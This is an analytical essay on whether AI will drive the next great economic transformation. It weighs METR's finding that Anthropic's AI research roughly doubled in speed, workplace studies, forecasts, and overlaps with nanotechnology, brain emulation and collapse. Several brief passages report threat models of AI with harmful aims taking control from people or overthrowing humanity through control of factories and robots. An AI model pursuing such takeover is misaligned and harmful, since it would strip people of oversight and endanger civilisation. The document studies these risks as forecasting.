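The most direct evidence of a feedback loop comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but that AI cannot yet develop its own successor without people. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, which could be biased, but a constant bias would not explain such a steep rise. The index also does not measure how much faster the company as a whole is working.

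METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic assessing whether its AI R&D was accelerating, with access to test scores for unreleased models and interviews with about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

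| Measure at Anthropic | Compared with before |
|---|---|
| Productivity with the newest model, by employees' own estimates | about 12 times |
| Code shipped per engineer | 8 times |
| Growth of the company's capability index | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same growth, if models from all developers are included | 1.4 times |

The smallest numbers deserve the most weight. The figure of 12 comes from informal polls, which METR considered very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Developers have misjudged AI's effect on their speed before. In METR's early 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster (METR, 2026). In a later trial, some of the same programmers took 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. The true gain may be larger, because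 the trial missed some of the programmers and tasks that benefit most.

The 1.4 in the last row comes from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), which also says the 1.9 could be from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable methods. Naam thinks much of the public acceleration was Anthropic catching up with its competitors.

The cause is even harder to establish. In spring 2026, Todd thought in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an unusually large increase in training computation might explain the newest results. METR is now confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it but would not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts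 for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast on the company's own index and 1.3 times as fast on the comparison with all developers. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the speed-up.

Readers cannot check METR's guess, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing this evidence would help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though they give it free use of their models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team.

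Anthropic itself had been more cautious in August, when it said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of Anthropic's report put the central estimate just below two and called that more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and the difference between 1.97 and 2 is too small to matter for a growth forecast. It matters to Anthropic because its safety policy sets extra requirements at a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

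### Would the speed-up feed itself?

A single speed-up does not produce explosive growth. If AI has doubled the pace of progress once and for all, Anthropic would make as much progress in the next year as it would have made in two years at the old rate. If the pace instead doubles again with every two years' worth of progress, as it roughly did over the past year, the company would make 3.4 years' worth in the next year. The formula would then reach infinity after about 17 months, much as Roodman's and von Foerster's curves do.

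After six months, however, the two assumptions give 1.0 and 1.2 years' worth of progress, so the average pace would be 2 or 2.5 times the old rate. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 covers both, so data up to October 2026 cannot show whether the loop sustains itself. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about several possible bottlenecks during the project and has little confidence in the result.

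Chip designers have used computers to design better chips for decades, so a technology can help improve itself without transforming the economy. But AI plays a more direct part in AI research than computers played in chip design. Assuming METR is right about both the doubling and its cause, the finding might be three to five times as likely if AI is about to transform the economy as it would be otherwise. The missing evidence and the 1.4 are good reasons to use a lower number.

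### Outside the laboratories

Studies of ordinary workplaces find modest gains. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found in *Generative AI at Work* (2025) that an AI assistant helped customer-support staff resolve about 15% more problems an hour. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard followed 25,000 Danish workers in occupations such as teaching, accounting and programming. By 2024, chatbots had no measurable effect on their pay or hours, and the data ruled out average effects larger than about 1%. Both studies covered systems far weaker than those of late 2026, so they are better evidence of how slowly gains spread than of what current models can do.

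Sales have grown much faster. Anthropic's annual revenue rate rose about 300-fold in three years, to $30 billion in early 2026, and reportedly neared $45 billion by May, which was only 0.04% of GWP. If revenue grew 300-fold again over three years, it would go from $30 billion to $9 trillion, and three more years at that pace would take it to 24 times today's world economy. Anthropic itself reportedly expected about $150 billion in 2029. Revenue shows that customers find the product useful, but extrapolating it is no better than extrapolating population was in 1960.

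World output is still growing at about 3% a year. That is only slight evidence against a coming transformation, because people who expect one and people who don't both predict little effect this early.

The step from better AI to a changed physical world is the least studied. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls it plausible that AI would improve very quickly once it automated all AI research. But it adds that hardly anyone has worked out how long even very capable AI systems would need to develop a particular technology. The only public example it identifies is Damon Binder's design for a solar power system that robots could build, which might double in size within weeks. His calculation assumes plentiful robot workers, whose availability is a large part of what needs to be shown.

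### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the last of the four requirements will take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing new methods from making useful products, and both from the slow process by which people and organisations change how they work. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity because owners first had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar course, and to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous, since nobody can learn whether a system is safe in a hospital without carefully trying it there.

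"AI as Normal Technology" counts electricity as a normal technology, even though it changed nearly everything over half a century. The paper's view is therefore compatible with AI mattering as much as the industrial revolution did, but not with explosive growth soon after a laboratory breakthrough.

It also predicts much of what people cite against it. Rising test scores are expected if methods improve quickly and their use lags behind. Faster research at Anthropic fits too, because AI can spread most easily at an AI company. The staff know the tools and can check most of the results, and no regulator has to approve a code change. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor told MIT Technology Review he was not surprised by the models' weakness on open-ended tasks.

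Their comparison with electricity is weaker for AI that can do a whole job. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings around electric motors, but an AI that could use a human worker's computer, attend the same meetings and learn from the same colleagues would require far less rearrangement. No present system can do that reliably, so their account fits the evidence of 2026 well, though it may fit less well by 2030.

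### Ten steps to 0.4%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) reached a much lower estimate in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They asked whether AI would do nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour by 2043. They split this into ten steps, estimated the probability of each step given the ones before it, and multiplied the probabilities. The table combines their five possible derailments into one row. The last column uses invented numbers to show how much the result changes if someone assigns higher probabilities to the steps that recent evidence bears on.

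| Step | 2023 estimate | Illustrative revision |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 90% |
| AI learns skills faster than people do | 40% | 70% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 60% |
| Cheap and capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enough | 46% | 60% |
| No derailment by regulation, deliberate delay, war, pandemic or depression | 38% | 38% |
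| All of these | 0.4% | 5% |

Later evidence has weakened the cost step most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders started from an estimate that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, at least 100,000 times the figure that Erdil and Besiroglu use. A language model with 100 billion active parameters that writes 100 words or word fragments a second needs about 2 × 10^13 operations a second. Systems of roughly this kind already complete some tasks that take people hours. They may need far more computation to do everything people do, but the brain now looks like a poor guide to the minimum. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that lower computing needs would also make it easier to produce enough chips.

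The derailment step has held up better over time. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow down. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, did not.

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps almost automatically produces a low answer, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit. Ten steps at 90% each give 35%, and ten at 58% give 0.4%. They defend the method by making each estimate conditional on the earlier steps, which is right but hard to do. If AI speeds up research, success at the early steps should greatly raise the chance of cheap robots and cheap computation. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were pessimistic about AI speeding up hardware progress, and METR's result doesn't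 refute that view because it concerns software.

The test is also very strict. AI that did most office work and research but no plumbing would fail it, and could still change the world as much as steam did. The 5% in the last column is therefore compatible with a much higher chance of transformative AI as this report defines it.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasts differ by decades, even among people who have seen the same evidence. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024) asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave an even chance of this by 2047, but an even chance of machines being able to do every occupation only by 2116. Since an occupation is a collection of tasks, the 69-year gap shows how much such answers depend on the wording.

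The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and, if so, expected it around 2050. Under the panel's demanding definition, AGI must outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts AI that improves itself without human help less than a year away. He quotes Todd, who extends Anthropic's automation figures to near-complete automation of its research by the end of 2027. Such extrapolations predict a date from six months of data, but adoption usually follows an S-shaped curve, which looks much the same at the start whether it levels off at 40% or 100%.

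Forecasters disagree partly because they are predicting different events. A company could automate its own research in 2028 even if the wider economy doesn't have capable robots until 2050. But forecasters have also been too cautious recently. thezvi notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies the question closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Being wrong in the same direction for a year or two is a reason to move a forecast earlier, but not to adopt the earliest date anyone has proposed.

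### How much the growth record still adds

We cannot simply multiply the ratios suggested above, because better models explain both the longer tasks and the faster research. Allowing for that overlap, and for the lack of any visible effect on world growth, the evidence as a whole might be 5 to 20 times as likely if AI is about to transform the economy as if it is not. This range is a judgement. The table applies it to the invented starting probabilities used earlier, which were 1% for AI before the growth record and 5% after it.

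| How many times likelier the evidence about AI is | AI transformation, without the growth record | With the growth record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 22% |
| 20 | 17% | 53% |
| 100 | 50% | 85% |

If the direct evidence about AI has a likelihood ratio of 5, the growth record multiplies the final probability by more than four. If the ratio is 100, the growth record less than doubles it. Karnofsky's argument therefore mattered most when there was little direct evidence. It matters less as that evidence improves, but it still lowers the amount of evidence a reader should demand.

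The direct evidence also distinguishes AI from rival technologies. Nobody has reported that embryo selection doubled the pace of genetics or that molecular factories are building better molecular factories. In the example, evidence with a ratio of 20 makes AI 20 times as probable as the rival technology. Someone who shares Garfinkel's doubts and ignores the growth record could still come to think an AI transformation is likely if the direct evidence became strong enough.

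## Whether the candidates exclude one another

A single future could contain more than one of AI, nanotechnology and collapse. AI systems might design the first nanofactory, or start the war that ends growth, and a forecaster could reasonably count either future under two headings. A higher probability for one candidate therefore need not leave less for the others, and the probability of an "AI transformation" depends partly on how people label futures.

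### From AI to robots to nanotechnology

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought describe how AI could lead to one of its supposed alternatives. They imagine robot factories building more and better robot factories, in three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. Manual workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI system could watch their work and advise them in real time. Davidson and Hadshar guess that output would double because individuals worked better, triple because firms were better run, and double again because office workers moved into manual jobs. They round the result to a tenfold gain. That estimate looks high, because doubling the number of manual workers would not double output without more machines and buildings.

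In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. The factories together must be able to make every machine they use, but no single robot has to copy itself. To estimate how fast the robots could multiply, Davidson and Hadshar note that American manufacturers produce value each year equal to about half of their physical capital. If all of that value went into new capital, the stock would double in about two years, and working day and night under AI management might cut that to one year. Elsewhere they say "a few years". A stock that doubles every year grows by 100% a year, while one that doubles every three years grows by 26%, just below the threshold for explosive growth.

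Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. If it takes three doublings, and the first takes a year, the total time for all later doublings is limited:

3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 6 years

Starting from a three-year doubling time, the limit is 18 years. Like Roodman's curve, this one must fail before it reaches infinity.

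The third stage is nanotechnology, roughly the kind Drexler described, because smaller machines take less time to build. Davidson and Hadshar think doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Epoch AI considers such comparisons weak evidence on their own. It also quotes Ajeya Cotra, who expects superhuman AI agents to develop molecular nanotechnology within a year or two of starting to invent their own successors. Epoch AI replies that the timing depends on how hard nanotechnology is to develop.

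Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to automate thinking before physical work. Office work leaves more records to learn from, and a company can run millions of copies of a program as soon as it has trained one, but it has to build each robot. If they are right, and Hanson is right that nanotechnology would take one to three centuries without AI, then AI comes first in most futures where nanotechnology transforms this century.

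### A disputed enzyme

AI has already contributed to rival fields on a much smaller scale. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a set of viral genes that Claude found "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 copies of Claude spent 21 hours examining more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One copy found a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats beside an odd enzyme. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool.

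Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that the repeats are highly active when the virus infects bacteria and appear as separate short RNAs. Nobody yet knows what the system does. Goel (2026) adds in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* that biologists already knew of the enzyme, so the new part was its surroundings.

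Even that may not have been new. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished research describes the same system. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre says he had put drafts of his dissertation into a private Claude account but cannot show that Anthropic took his work. He thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than "autonomous discovery" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist in Texas, points out that four of the six authors are senior experts in the field.

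Even if Anthropic's account is right, AI sped up only one step. The company says such a search would take an experienced scientist weeks to months. If the search takes three months of a three-year project, cutting it to a day would finish the project about 8% sooner. The rest of the work is mostly in the laboratory, and Yuval Elani of Imperial College London says in the same article that robots "aren't really close" to doing laboratory work.

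Other cases are less contentious. Fierce Biotech's *Nobel Laureate Jennifer Doudna enters AI protein design arena* describes how Doudna's gene-editing team used AI to design a new protein that can bind to and cut DNA. In energy, Google DeepMind and Commonwealth Fusion Systems announced in October 2025 that they would use AI to help control the plasma in Commonwealth's planned fusion reactor.

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, offers a rule for deciding whether AI should get the credit if one of these projects eventually transformed the economy. His definition of transformative AI includes systems that could do, without help, everything human scientists do to develop another technology that then drives the transition. This part of the definition would cover a nanofactory that AI could have developed alone, but not a gene-editing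 revolution that began with Claude's search, because biologists still had to test what the search found.

Some such rule is necessary because computers have helped with nearly all science for decades and could otherwise be credited with all of it. But the rule also means that a forecast of transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense already includes any rival technology that AI could develop by itself.

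### When AI causes the collapse

Collapse overlaps with AI too. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists several dangers of very fast AI progress, including new weapons, such as bioweapons and drone swarms, and AI with harmful aims taking control from people. If an AI system helped design a pathogen that destroyed civilisation, that future would belong under AI, biotechnology and collapse at once.

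The candidates' probabilities can depend heavily on which heading an outcome goes under. Ord estimates a 1 in 6 chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, which includes a 1 in 10 chance of one caused by AI. Moving catastrophes caused by AI from "collapse" to "AI" cuts the probability of collapse by more than half without changing Ord's estimates.

A boom could also come before the collapse. Davidson and Hadshar warn that a faster industrial explosion could let AI overthrow humanity sooner, because many ways of doing so require control of new factories and robots. An observer would then see an AI transformation during the boom and a collapse 50 years later. If AI destroyed civilisation without any boom, it would not be transformative under Cotra's definition, which requires very fast growth, but it presumably would be under Karnofsky's looser one.

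### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation is hard to classify for a different reason. In a 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson guesses that the best chance of building human-level machine intelligence within a century is to copy a brain. Scientists would scan one in enough detail to record every part of every neuron, model how each kind of part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and run the combined model on a computer. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he compares this to moving a program to a new type of computer, which a programmer can do without understanding how the program works.

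Hanson expected the models of neurons to take longer than the scans or the computers. Scanning has made limited progress. In 2024, researchers published a map of all the connections between the roughly 140,000 neurons in an adult fruit fly's brain. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons, and a map of connections is not yet a working model.

An emulation would have the same economic effect as an AI worker, because investment could produce more copies of it. Hanson thought the first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less.

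In 1994 Hanson treated emulation as something that might arrive before AI, and in 2008 as a route to machine intelligence. The better classification depends on the question. Emulations belong with AI in predictions of their effect on growth, because both supply labour. But if the question is when emulations will arrive, they belong with neuroscience, because a language model's test scores are of very little help in predicting how soon anyone can scan a brain.

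A reader's comment on Forethought's essay suggests another mixed case. Biologists might grow large amounts of living material as quickly as fruit flies multiply, then reshape it into big "biorobots" that build factories. Biotechnology would produce these biorobots, but they would do the work of the second stage's robots. A later Forethought podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, calls that stage "autonomous replicators", a term broad enough to include biorobots.

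### One set of beliefs, three ways to sort them

An invented example shows how much the labels can matter. Suppose someone divides this century's possible futures as follows.

| Future | Probability | First cause | What directly raises output | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over most work | 10% | AI | AI | Boom |
| AI develops nanofactories | 8% | AI | Nanotechnology | Boom |
| People develop nanofactories without such AI | 2% | Nanotechnology | Nanotechnology | Boom |
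| Brain emulations take over most work | 2% | Neuroscience | Emulation | Boom |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 6% | AI | Nothing | Collapse |
| War or disease causes a catastrophe without AI | 4% | War or disease | Nothing | Collapse |
| No upheaval | 68% | None | Ordinary progress | Steady or slowing growth |

Sorting the candidates by first cause gives AI a 24% probability. Sorting them by the technology that directly raises output gives it 10%, or 12% if emulations count as AI. Sorting them by final outcome gives a 22% chance of a boom and a 10% chance of a collapse, and AI is not a separate category. Two people with these same beliefs could therefore disagree about whether AI is the most likely source of radical change because they sort the candidates differently.

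Lists that mix causes with outcomes can also count futures twice. AI is the first cause in 24% of futures, another technology raises output in 12%, and a collapse happens in 10%. These add up to 46%, but the total chance of upheaval is only 32%, because futures in which AI develops nanofactories or causes a collapse are counted twice.

The same evidence can raise or lower AI's share, depending on how the futures are sorted. Suppose chemists make a discovery that is twice as likely in the two nanofactory futures as in any other. If we sort by first cause, AI's share rises from 24% to 29%, since AI develops most of the nanofactories. If we sort by direct technology, it falls from 10% to 9%, since both nanofactory futures count toward nanotechnology.

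### What "next" means

"The next great transformation" could mean the technology that is invented first or the one that changes the world first. *Transformative AI and Scenario Planning for AI X-risk* emphasises how uncertain the gaps are between the creation of transformative AI, its deployment and its effect on society. Crafts estimates that steam power took more than a century after Newcomen's first engine to have a large effect on British growth.

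When the gap between a technology's arrival and its main effects is that long, a technology that arrives later can transform the economy first. For example, AI might be able to do most jobs by 2040, but regulation and slow adoption might delay its main effects until 2065. Nanofactories might arrive in 2050 and transform industry by 2055.

A rival that came first could also affect when AI arrives. Cheap fusion power would cut the cost of running data centres, and cognitive enhancement might produce better AI researchers. A large war or pandemic would probably delay AI by destroying factories or interrupting research. Emulation could either delay AI or hasten it. In his 1994 article, Hanson predicts that easy copying would push wages down, and that low-paid emulations would use fewer computers and other aids to productivity. That would weaken the incentive to develop AI. But some emulations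 could be AI researchers who think many times faster than people, and they seem likely to speed up AI more than low wages would slow it.

People also disagree about the order of events within AI. In his blog post *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson argues that factories can already double physical capital in weeks or months, so the whole economy could double every month or so if machines replaced nearly all human workers. He adds that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, will come after this economic explosion if it requires machines at least as smart as people.

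Davidson and Hadshar expect the opposite order, because AI research involves a narrower range of tasks than physical work does. The evidence from 2026 supports their view so far. Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research by the company's own measure, and nothing similar has happened in factories.

### Why "AI first" needs its own evidence

A defender of the step from the growth record to AI might welcome all this overlap. If AI would develop the other technologies anyway, "something radical" and "AI" are almost the same forecast. But the argument assumes that AI comes first, as a simple product shows:

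P(AI is the first cause) = P(upheaval) × P(AI is the first cause, given an upheaval)

In the invented example this is 32% × 75% = 24%. The growth record can raise the first factor, but it provides almost no evidence about the second, which is the chance that AI comes before the other candidates. Someone who accepts the 32% but gives AI only a 25% chance of being the first cause gets 8%.

Supporters of other technologies can use overlap in the same way. If people born through embryo selection invented AI, biotechnology would be the first cause and AI one of its products. If nanofactories built the computers that made AI possible, nanotechnology would be the first cause.

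In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson argues that the thousands of factors affecting growth could form millions of feedback loops, yet he counts only about five great accelerations, including two before humans existed. Anyone who favours a particular loop therefore needs "strong additional arguments". He aims this argument at the intelligence explosion, but it applies equally to his own preferred loop, which he supports with growth theory.

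Some arguments for AI coming first don't depend on estimates of past world output. AI systems can do much longer tasks than they could three years ago, and they appear to be speeding up research at one of the companies that build them. A child born from a selected embryo, by contrast, needs about two decades to grow up.
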